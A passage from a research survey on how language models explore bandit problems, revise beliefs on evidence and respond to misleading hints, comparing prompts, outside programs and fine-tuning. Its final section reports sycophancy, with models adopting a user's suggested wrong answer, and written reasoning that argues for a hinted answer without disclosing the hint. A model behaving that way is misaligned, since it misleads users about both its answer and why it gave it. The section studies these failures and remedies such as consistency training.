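| A | 45 of 75 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| B | 10 of 20 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| C | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.16 |

A *greedy* player, who always takes the best average, chooses A. UCB with α = 0.5 chooses B. If B then fails to pay, its UCB value falls to 0.71 and the rule returns to A. With α = 1, the rule chooses C because its average, from only five tries, is very uncertain. If the true payout rates equalled these averages, the player's regret so far would be 20 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 4.

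### Prompting GPT-4 to explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on a problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers combined five two-way choices into 32 prompt designs. The prompt could describe buttons or advertisements, include or omit a hint about the need to explore, list every past result or summarise them as counts and averages, ask for reasoning or only an answer, and ask for one option or a probability for each. GPT-4 was expensive, so the main experiment tested it on only ten configurations, with ten runs of 100 rounds each.

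Luck strongly affects total payouts over so few rounds, so the researchers counted *suffix failures*, runs in which the model never chose the best button in the second half.

| GPT-4 prompt | Suffix failures |
|---|---|
| Basic | 50% |
| With reasoning | 50% |
| With a summary | 60% |
| With a hint to explore | 70% |
| With hint, summary and reasoning | 30% |
| The same, with an extra reminder to reason | 0% |

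The greedy strategy failed in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%. GPT-4 also avoided suffix failures in two other configurations, where it was asked for probabilities, but it kept spreading its choices across the buttons and never concentrated on the best one. Only the last prompt in the table led to adequate exploration. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

To test the role of the summary, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the successful prompt 40 times for 200 rounds, with and without it. Suffix failures were 3% with the summary and 12% with the raw list. They concluded that an outside summary is important, and warned that one may be hard to design in more complex settings. But the difference is about one failed run against five, which could be chance, and median reward was higher with the raw list. The evidence that the summary helped is weaker than the evidence that nearly all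 the other prompts failed.

### Supplying more of the algorithm

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, compared several kinds of help on 16 bandit problems with five or 20 options. They used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion weights and Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. Besides a summary, they tried a prompt that gave the calculated values of both terms of the UCB formula for every option, so the model only had to add each pair and choose the largest total. They also put five example games played by UCB in the prompt, and fine-tuned Flash to predict UCB's choices.

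The table gives each method's win rate, the percentage of its comparisons with other methods in which it earned significantly more. The rate therefore depends partly on which methods were compared. "Processed" means that the example or training games contained calculated figures instead of the raw list of results.

| Help | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
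| None (raw history) | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
| Both UCB terms | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |
| Example games, raw | – | – | 27.5 | 39.1 |
| Example games, processed | – | – | 50.2 | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuning, raw | – | – | 65.6 | – |
| Fine-tuning, processed | – | – | 28.3 | – |

UCB scored 90.6. The fine-tuned Flash did better than Pro with any kind of help, which strongly favors training, although the comparison didn't include a fine-tuned Pro. The format of the training data mattered a lot, since the same method scored 65.6 with raw histories and 28.3 with processed ones. Training also transferred to harder bandits. After fine-tuning on easy problems with five options, Flash's win rate on hard problems with 20 options was 48.4%, compared with 43.0% for example games and 34.0% for a summary alone.

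The UCB terms helped surprisingly little. The Gemini models did no better with them than with a plain summary, and both Gemma models did worse with them than with the raw history. Adding two numbers and picking the largest total should be easy, so the models must often have chosen by some other rule.

In a second task, the language model recommended films to a series of users with different tastes. Simple averages help little here, so the program fitted a statistical model to past ratings and supplied an estimate and an uncertainty bonus for each film.

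| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Without the program's numbers | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 0.0 | 46.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 28.6 | 89.3 |

The matching algorithm scored 96.4. A fine-tuned model nearly matched that score, but only when it was still given the algorithm's calculations. It had learned to use them well but still needed them to perform at that level.

### Greediness and the gap between knowing and doing

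*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examined why Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights explore poorly. The models played for 50 rounds, and the paper identified three failures.

The most common failure was *greediness*, settling on the best of the few options already tried. With ten buttons, the 2B model tried 4 on average and the larger models tried 6.5. They tried hardly any new ones after the tenth round. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

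*Frequency bias* means choosing the option that appears most often in the history, even if its rewards are low. The researchers wrote histories that repeated one button up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the repeated button in as many as 96% of cases. The 27B model did so in only 14%, but it was still greedy.

The last failure is the *knowing–doing gap*, in which a model works out what to do and then does something else. The researchers had the 27B model write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But when the calculation was correct, the model chose the right button in only 21% of cases and the greedy one in 58% (the paper's introduction gives 64%). The paper defines the greedy choice as the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried, so it differs from the right choice only when the right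 choice is an untried button. The gap in this experiment is therefore that the model calculated it should try a new button, then chose one it had already tried.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that an easy remedy for such cases is to have an external interpreter run the algorithm the model wrote. The model would still have to identify the problem and choose a method.

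### What an outside program can add

Schmied and colleagues also tried several additions that could work without training, including random moves, a summary and self-correction. The simplest addition, in which a program tried every button once before the model took over, worked best. With this start, the 27B model nearly matched UCB. It could evidently use the evidence well once something else had collected it, much as DeepSeek-R1 could interpret a good record in the blicket game but explored no better than chance. The method needs one round per option, so it can't work when there are more possible experiments than rounds.

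*DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested a more flexible procedure with Llama 3.1 8B. The model lists several possible actions, and a program scores each one by the probability the model assigns to its wording. The program then picks an action at random. The choice is nearly even at first and later increasingly favors the highest-scoring action.

| Player | Regret after 500 rounds |
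|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 34.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DORA | 28.7 |
| UCB | 17.6 |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most probable one. A player would have a regret of 90.0 if it chose the best button in every round of two runs out of 20 and never in the other 18. The model seems to have kept choosing one button in each run, usually the wrong one. Raising the temperature to 1.5 alone removed most of the regret, so much of DORA's advantage over the ordinary model probably comes simply from adding randomness. The remaining advantage depends on a schedule the researchers supplied for exploring early and exploiting late.

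### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on the payouts they earned. Regret fell for both. The 2B model's exploration declined at first, but after 30,000 updates it was trying an additional 12% of the buttons. Its frequency bias roughly halved when the history contained few repetitions but remained strong when there were many.

Adding one point to the reward for each untried button the model pressed during training raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. Fine-tuning on UCB's choices worked better still and brought the 2B model's regret close to UCB's. The paper also concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing–doing gap, but its main experiments measured the gap in the 27B model and trained only the two smaller models, so they don't test this directly.

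A model with low average regret can still have a serious weakness. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, some by imitating worked UCB calculations and others by reinforcement learning. One version was rewarded for choosing the same option as UCB, with no guidance on how to reason. The trained models' average regret was comparable to UCB's, even in games six times as long as those in training. But they were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Some had lower average regret than UCB because they explored less. For an investigator who has only one chance, the lower average may not justify the greater risk of missing the best option.

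Reinforcement learning also does not always increase exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measured what share of the important places, objects and states Qwen3-4B found when it explored text-based environments without a task. Training that rewarded only task success, and so gave the model little incentive to explore, reduced that share from 28.5% to 18.8%.

### Newer models and misleading names

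In most of these experiments, the buttons' names gave no clue to their payouts. Real options have meaningful names, and a model brings expectations to them. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) varied the names in a three-option game played by Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. In the main results, each option's payout was fixed, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The program summarised the history.

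The table gives regret from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). Each range covers three settings: an explicit bandit problem, a farm and a clothing shop. In the middle column, the best option was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and in the last column these names were swapped.

| Player | Random strings as names | Helpful names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
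| Qwen3-32B | 0.15–0.16 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.90 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.29–0.47 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.13–0.15 | 0.17–0.27 |
| UCB, which ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With meaningless names, Qwen and Gemini matched UCB, so these models no longer show the basic failure to explore in a very easy game with a summary. The failure returned in full for the two open models when the names were swapped. In the clothing shop, OLMo chose the worst option in every round. Gemini was mostly unaffected, but its regret rose to 0.56 in the shop when the misleading names required knowledge of clothing and of the customer.

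Austin and colleagues then warned the models that names might mislead, with or without also telling them to explore. Both prompts usually reduced regret when the names were misleading and increased it when they were helpful, but the size of these effects varied widely. The prompts made the models trust names less in general, which helps only if the user already suspects that the names are wrong. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

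The models also explored much more after a negative payout than after a positive one. An experimenter might therefore change a model's choices by subtracting a constant from every payout, which would not change UCB's choices.

Some older evidence suggests that models can do well without help. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families beat people on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose among four decks of cards. However, this psychology test is famous, and the good decks were C and D, as in the standard version, so the models may have remembered which decks to choose.

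### The gap in more capable models

Stronger models from 2026 show a related problem in a harder task. In *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), four models each managed an importer's stock for 26 weeks while hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, came and went. Each week, the model wrote its assessment of the situation and placed an order. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 matches a Bayesian program that has the same information as the model.

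| Model | Hidden problems named | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The models were about equally good at detecting problems, but two of them did worse than the rule that detected none. Their mistakes included ordering both too little and too much. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a port blockage in one run, then stopped ordering because it counted the goods stuck behind the blockage as available stock. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 were already on the way.

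Greediness doesn't explain these errors, and they may not show the same gap. Gemma had calculated the right action before choosing another, whereas a model that names a blocked port may still not know how much to order. The Bayesian program had the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description. Still, the study shows that a correct diagnosis is weak evidence of a good decision, even in recent models. Deb and Krishnan gave no strategy advice in the prompt and did no fine-tuning, so neither remedy has been tested on this task.

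### The model's share and the algorithm's

In a plain bandit problem, the language model contributes very little. UCB alone beat every assisted or fine-tuned model in Nie and colleagues' comparison. The successful interventions each supplied something the model lacked. A summary provides a tally of past results, a forced first round ensures exploration, and imitation training builds UCB's whole strategy into the weights. Reinforcement learning on payouts is the clearest case of a model improving without an algorithm to copy, but in Schmied and colleagues' experiments the model's exploration remained worse than UCB's.

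With helpful names, Qwen and OLMo had almost no regret, while UCB, which ignores names, had to spend rounds on options whose names indicated that they were poor. This suggests using the model for initial estimates and a program to make sure that every serious option still gets tested. The program would waste a few rounds when the model's estimates are right, but limit the loss when they are wrong. This combination would be worth comparing with fine-tuning on a mixture of helpful and misleading names.

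In all the experiments that supplied UCB, the researchers knew they had built a bandit problem and which algorithm suited it. A harder test for current models would give them a raw record of results and a Python tool without naming the problem. If a model then wrote and ran a suitable algorithm, it would have chosen the method itself, although the calculation would still happen outside its weights.

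## Revising beliefs on evidence: prompts against training on an ideal reasoner's answers

In a bandit game, each payout changes an average by a known amount. Evidence about a scientific hypothesis is harder to use, because the investigator has to judge how strongly each result counts for or against the hypothesis. For some tasks, a program can calculate the correct response to each piece of evidence, and researchers have fine-tuned models to imitate such programs. In the comparisons so far, this training has worked much better than prompting, though researchers tested only a few prompts, most of them simple.

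### The right size for an update

When the only question is whether a hypothesis is true or false, Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, which are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × p(result if true) / p(result if false)

Suppose a biologist assigns a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that a drug suppresses a certain gene. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An experiment then produces a result that has a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 6, raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability of the hypothesis to 0.6.

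The *weight of evidence* is ten times the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, which here is 7.8 decibans. A reasoner under-reacts if their belief moves by less than this weight and over-reacts if it moves by more. A biologist who moved only to 0.38 would have given the result half its proper weight, and one who moved to 0.90 would have given it double, as if two independent experiments had each produced it.

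A low final probability doesn't prove that someone under-reacted to the evidence, because a person who began at 0.02 and gave the same result its full weight would end at only 0.11.

### Learning a traveller's preferences

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested belief revision with a simulated flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each of the 624 simulated users has a fixed preference for each feature, ranging from strongly preferring low values to strongly preferring high ones. A user who picks a $750 non-stop flight over slower, cheaper ones may want a short trip, no stops or even a high price, and the user's later choices help the model distinguish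 between these explanations.

The ideal reasoner is a program that starts with all 624 users equally likely and removes those who would have chosen differently. It then recommends a flight using the average preferences of the users who remain. After each round, the researchers tested the program and the models on 100 new sets of flights. The program's accuracy rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth, compared with 33% for random guessing.

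Most of the eight language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%. Llama 3.3 70B improved most, from 45% to 58%. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, for example that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and none was a reasoning model.

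### Training on educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 five-round conversations. In one version of the training data, the assistant always recommended the flight that the user would choose. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian program's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows percent accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

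| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

Both kinds of training taught the models to improve over the rounds, but the guesses were clearly the better teacher.

Training on the program's guesses, which are sometimes wrong, works better than training on correct answers. Qiu and colleagues tested whether the errors themselves help, perhaps by preventing a model from memorising its training data. When they trained Gemma on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, it reached only 45% accuracy. A likelier explanation is that the program's guesses depend on evidence the model can see, whereas a user's early choices depend partly on preferences that the conversation hasn't yet revealed,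 so the model can't learn to predict them reliably.

### Prompts and an outside program on the same task

The researchers also tried several prompts on Gemma 2 9B. In some experiments, they asked the model to rate the user's preferences and had a program choose the flight that best matched those ratings. The table gives percentage accuracy after five rounds.

| Help given to Gemma 2 9B | Model chooses the flight | Program chooses from the model's stated beliefs |
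|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 48 |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 39 | 46 |
| Its own stated beliefs, added to the prompt | 38 | 53 |
| The ideal program's beliefs, added to the prompt | 38 | 62 |
| Fine-tuning on the ideal program's guesses | 76 | 72 |

No prompt helped the model choose flights noticeably better. The model hardly improved even in the fourth row, where it no longer had to infer the preferences. It evidently had trouble applying them too, much like the models that calculated the right button in the bandit game and then pressed another. The flight task therefore measures how well a model applies preferences as well as how well it revises beliefs.

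Having a program make the choice recovered some of the loss, but much less than training did. This approach also raised GPT-4.1 Mini from 42% to 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 51% to 57%.

These results are strong evidence against prompting a small model that answers almost immediately, but much weaker evidence about current models. In the ProteinWorld experiments, Gemma 4 31B calculated a posterior correctly once it could reason at length, and newer models might do the same on the flight task. Qiu and colleagues left reasoning models to future work.

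### Real travellers

The program is ideal only if, as it assumes, users never choose against their own preferences. Otherwise, one careless choice can make it permanently rule out the correct description of a user. When Qiu and colleagues made between 10% and 60% of the simulated choices inconsistent, the fine-tuned Gemma model did better than the program it had learned from.

The same happened with 500 human participants, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The fine-tuned models outperformed the program and kept improving over the rounds. The untrained models did well from the start but didn't improve, probably because most people want cheap flights and a stereotype of the typical traveller fits them. A model can therefore predict a user's choices well without having learned anything from that user's earlier ones.

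### Forecasts that move too far

In the flight task, accuracy doesn't show whether a model under-reacted or over-reacted. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, measured the direction of the error in forecasts. They showed Qwen3-32B 40 numbers from a series that follows the rule

next value = ρ × current value + random shock

and asked for the next two values. The constant ρ sets how much of each value persists. If ρ is 0.4 and the latest value is 50, the best forecast of the next one is 20. If ρ is 0, the past is useless and the best forecast is always 0.

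Because the model forecasts two steps ahead each time, it predicts every value twice, once before and once after seeing the number that precedes it. The difference between the two predictions is the revision. The researchers then fitted the equation

actual value − latest forecast = a + b × revision

If the model uses new numbers correctly, its revisions don't predict its remaining errors, and b is zero. A negative b means the model tends to revise too far. When b is −0.456, a forecast that has risen by 10 is on average 4.56 too high, apart from the constant a, so a rise of about 5.4 would have been right. A positive b would mean revisions are too small.

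In the first prompt, the researchers told the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor". In the second, they explained extrapolation bias, the tendency to assume that recent trends will continue, and told the model to avoid it. They also fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 forecasting problems, with the best possible forecast as the target. They tested all versions on new series.

| ρ | Ordinary prompt | Rational investor | Warning | Fine-tuned |
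|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The investor prompt made almost no difference. The warning roughly halved over-reaction at ρ = 0.8 but barely reduced it at ρ = 0, where over-reaction was worst. After fine-tuning, which cost a few hundred dollars, no coefficient differed significantly from zero.

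Random errors in the forecasts can also make b negative. If a forecast is too high by accident, the revision is too high and the remaining error too low by the same amount, so b measures excessive movement of any kind. But the latest forecasts did improve. At ρ = 0, where they should all be zero, their standard deviation fell from 18.9 to 4.0.

The earlier, two-step forecasts are less reassuring. At ρ = 0, they should also be zero, but their average rose from 3.0 before training to 6.0 after. They varied less after training, so they were closer to zero overall despite the stronger upward bias. The regression can't detect this bias because, when the latest forecast is correct, its errors are unpredictable whatever the model predicted earlier.

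Gao and colleagues argue that the bias is encoded in the weights and that correcting it requires changing them. Their experiments don't establish this, because the warning reduced the bias and neither prompt explained how to make a better forecast. A stronger prompt would include instructions to estimate from the 40 numbers how much of each value persists, then multiply the latest value by that estimate. They also don't state whether Qwen3-32B was in thinking mode, which could greatly affect such a calculation.

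### Stock returns, where the ideal forecast is unknown

The second experiment used monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500 share index. Nobody can calculate the ideal forecast for these returns, so Gao and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on the returns that actually followed, from 2001 to 2011, and tested it on returns from 2016 to 2024.

The table shows how each forecast changed, on average, when last month's return was 10 percentage points higher and the other past returns stayed the same.

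| Forecast | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +3.9 |
| Rational investor | +4.3 |
| Warning | +2.3 |
| Fine-tuned on actual returns | −1.2 |
| Actual returns in the test period | −0.5 |

Training reversed the model's forecast that recent winners would keep winning. Returns did reverse, but considerably less than the trained model predicted. Its forecasts also averaged 2.9% a month, although actual returns averaged 1.1% and the untrained model's average had been correct. Training changed the relationship between forecasts and later returns from negative to positive, but both sets of forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns.

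Training replaced a large error with a smaller one in the opposite direction and introduced excessive optimism, so the researchers' description of the bias as corrected is not quite accurate. The model had no ideal forecast to imitate and had to learn from very noisy outcomes in one historical period.

### Familiar laws and conflicting data

Scientific models also have prior beliefs, which may be hard to overcome. If a model assigns a familiar law 1,000 times the probability of an unfamiliar one, the data must favour the unfamiliar law by more than 30 decibans before that law becomes more probable.

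Chauhan (2026) tests this in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* by altering well-known laws of physics, for instance making gravity weaken with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and must propose an equation. A program checks whether the equation predicts new data and, separately, whether it matches the true law.

The tested agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Code with Python tools, sometimes departed from the familiar law. It identified the altered gravity exponent in four of five trials. In one trial, it detected that the orbit slowly rotated, which an exponent of 2 would not produce. But only one of the five gravity equations predicted the new data well enough to pass, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits.

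The drag trials had the opposite result. All five equations predicted well, but only one matched the altered law, in which drag grows with speed to the power 1.6. In one trial, the agent's own analysis gave an exponent of about 1.54, yet it chose the familiar value of 1 because that was simpler. Agents in simulated laboratories also often fail to use results they have gathered. In this case, however, the simpler law passed the prediction test, so preferring it wasn't obviously unreasonable.

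The study is too incomplete to measure how much familiar laws hinder the agent. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials, and only two of those 22 used unaltered laws. He had not finished checking whether the data could distinguish the altered laws from the familiar ones. He compared neither prompts nor fine-tuning. A useful prompt to try would require the agent to report its best-fitting exponent, with a margin of error, before it names a law.

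### How strongly models weigh biological results

Igoe and colleagues measured how much weight models give to individual results. Their hypotheses, half of which were true, came from real data on how drugs affect genes in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are linked to human traits. A model gave each hypothesis a probability, then revised it as the researchers revealed up to 16 related results one at a time.

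The Ibis0 models are three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on 96,000 hypotheses with known outcomes. One states a probability immediately, one reasons first, and the third, the classifier, outputs a number directly instead of writing text. In the table, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. The ranking score is the chance that a true hypothesis receives a higher probability than a false one.

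| Model | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking mode | 0.297 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 |
| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, thinking mode | 0.207 | 0.73 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 |

The two frontier models ranked hypotheses fairly well but had worse Brier scores than a constant answer of 0.5, mainly because their probabilities were too low. This may be partly because the test was artificially balanced. In the original data, only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene measurements were positive, so a low starting probability would be sensible in ordinary research. Claude Opus 5 had a much better Brier score (0.202) on genetic variants, where most published findings are positive.

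Igoe and colleagues therefore also measured the size of updates separately from the starting point. Their slope β is the weight the evidence deserved, judged by how often the hypotheses turned out to be true, divided by the weight the model gave it. The biologist who moved from 0.2 to 0.90 would have a β of 0.5. Every model had a β below 1, which means it over-reacted. Qwen3 without thinking mode had a β of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The version of Ibis0 that answers immediately reached 0.89.

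This last figure covers only updates in which the stated probability changed, and Ibis0 left its probability unchanged after 68% of the results. Random variation in a model's answers also makes β look lower, for the same reason that it makes b negative in the forecasting experiment. The classifier has no such variation and still had a β of only 0.41, despite making the best predictions overall. A model can therefore reach good final probabilities without updating correctly on each result.

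Training also made the updates more consistent. The combined weight of a supporting and a refuting result should equal the sum of their separate weights. The discrepancy was 7.5 decibans in Qwen3 without thinking mode, nearly as much as the entire update in the biologist's example. It was below 1 deciban in the two versions of Ibis0 that write their answers.

The researchers tried one prompt, which told the models to start from a probability of 0.5. It made the probabilities somewhat more accurate but worsened the ranking. A simple formula that rescaled the finished probabilities worked better and came close to Ibis0's calibration (the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies) without changing any weights. But the formula could not improve the ranking, and fitting it required known outcomes, as training did.

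### Training for tasks without an ideal answer

If a program can calculate the ideal answer, a developer may not need to train a model to imitate the program. On the simulated travellers, the program scored 81% and the best fine-tuned model scored 76%. Training is easier to justify if the skill transfers to tasks for which nobody can write such a program.

Qiu and colleagues tested this with online shopping. A user might want a machine-washable shirt in a certain size, and the model had to infer this from the user's choices among real products with long descriptions. The table gives percent accuracy after five rounds.

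| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct flight answers | Trained on Bayesian flight guesses | Trained on shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

This is good evidence of transfer, since flights and shirts have little in common. But the shopping task had the same sequence of recommendations and feedback as the flight task, and for Qwen, training on correct flight answers produced most of the gain. Training directly on the shopping task worked even better, so training on Bayesian guesses about flights is most useful when data from the target task are scarce.

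The other option is to train on real outcomes. Rewards like Igoe and colleagues' favour honest probabilities without anyone calculating the ideal ones, but the method needs many settled cases, and what the model learns may not transfer well. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on the third, it kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Its Brier scores in the unfamiliar fields were 0.234, 0.254 and 0.299, so it clearly beat a constant answer of 0.5 in only one of them. Even the improvement in calibration may come mostly from learning that half of the hypotheses are true, which would be harmful in a field where few are.

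Better beliefs also didn't always lead to better choices of experiment. When prompted to pick the most informative of 16 experiments, Ibis0 did no better than the other prompted models. When a program used Ibis0's beliefs to calculate each experiment's expected information gain, its first choice yielded 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 for any prompted model. That comparison favours the program, because Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0's beliefs to score the choices. The program was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the probability given to the correct conclusion.

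## Misleading hints in question answering: consistency training against prompts

Some hints in a prompt carry no evidence and should not affect a language model's answer, but they often do. If a user says "I think the answer is B", a model becomes more likely to choose B, a tendency called *sycophancy*. If every worked example in the prompt has the answer A, a model tends to choose A for the next question. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding instructions, by removing the hint from the prompt, and by fine-tuning the model to answer as if the hint were absent.

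### How a hint changes an answer

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5-Turbo answered a multiple-choice question about an oil spill. Without a hint, the model reasoned that oil spills usually reduce the available nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt suggested B, the model argued instead that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients. The new explanation didn't mention the suggestion, so it reads like an ordinary argument about oil.

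The researchers score this effect by comparing the same questions with and without the hint, which always points to a wrong option:

biased reasoning rate = share of answers matching the hint − share choosing the same option without it

Suppose a model picks the wrong options that the hints point to on 15 of 100 questions when the hints are absent, and on 38 when they are present. Its rate of following the hints is the difference, 23 percentage points. Subtracting the 15 accounts for times when the model picks the hinted option through an ordinary mistake.

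Chua and colleagues also read 1,040 responses that followed a hint. Responses mentioned the hint for only two of the nine kinds tested, in 4% of cases each for the original model. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes the same pattern, in which a hint shifts a model's answers but its reasoning never mentions the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves out the hint. This disagreement doesn't affect the biased reasoning rate, which counts only answers.

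### Training on the answer to the clean prompt

Chua and colleagues' method, *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), has three steps.

1. The model answers a question without a hint (the *clean prompt*), and the researchers save its reasoning and answer.
2. They add a hint to the question, pointing to a randomly chosen option.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the saved response to the question with the hint.

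This is distillation from the model's own answers, so nobody needs to know which answers are right. Because the choice in step 2 is random, the hint is sometimes correct, which keeps the model from learning simply to avoid the hinted option.

The training set had 10,000 of these pairs, half with written reasoning, and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. Each hint was a suggestion from the user, worded in one of 64 ways and placed at various points in the prompt. The researchers took training questions from three datasets and most test questions from four others. They also trained a control model on the same kind of responses, but with no hints in the prompts.

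The table gives the biased reasoning rate in percent. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it gives the share of answers that changed.

| Hint | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
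| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square that marked the right answers in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Bet whose outcome makes a good choice look bad, or the reverse | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT removed 86% of the effect of the hint it trained on and 37% of the average effect of the others. Some of this came from retraining the model on its own answers, which by itself removed 28% and 12%, respectively. When the training hint had a single wording instead of 64, BCT reduced the effect of the other hints by only 20%.

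The training transferred least to misleading arguments and to the order of the answer options. A misleading argument gives the model flawed steps to copy as well as an answer to favour. Every prompt lists the options in some order, so the model has no clean version to learn from. The training also did not make the model more consistent when the researchers reworded a question without adding a hint.

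Chua and colleagues checked whether training removed only the obvious errors, where the reasoning contradicts the answer. One question asked what would strengthen economic growth, and a worked example in the prompt gave the wrong answer, a falling stock of capital goods. In one response, GPT-3.5-Turbo explained why that option was unlikely and then chose it anyway. In another, it argued that a falling stock can mean that firms are investing in better technology. The second kind of error, which is harder for a reader to catch, made up 27.2% of the original model's sampled responses and 15.1% after BCT.

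The side effect on clean prompts was small, with accuracy falling from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as for the control. But on tasks where following the instructions meant repeating a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, which suggests that the model had become somewhat too likely to disregard what users wrote.

### Instructions and rewriting

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tried to correct the same kind of error without training. They gave LLaMA-2-70B-chat 200 factual questions along with a user's tentative opinion, which suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or rejected the right one.

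The main procedure prompts the model twice, first to extract the question and any useful context while leaving out the user's opinion, and then to answer in an unbiased way from the extracted text alone. For example, a user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. The model agreed and invented details of Depp's role in the band. After rewriting the question without the suggestion, it correctly named Keanu Reeves.

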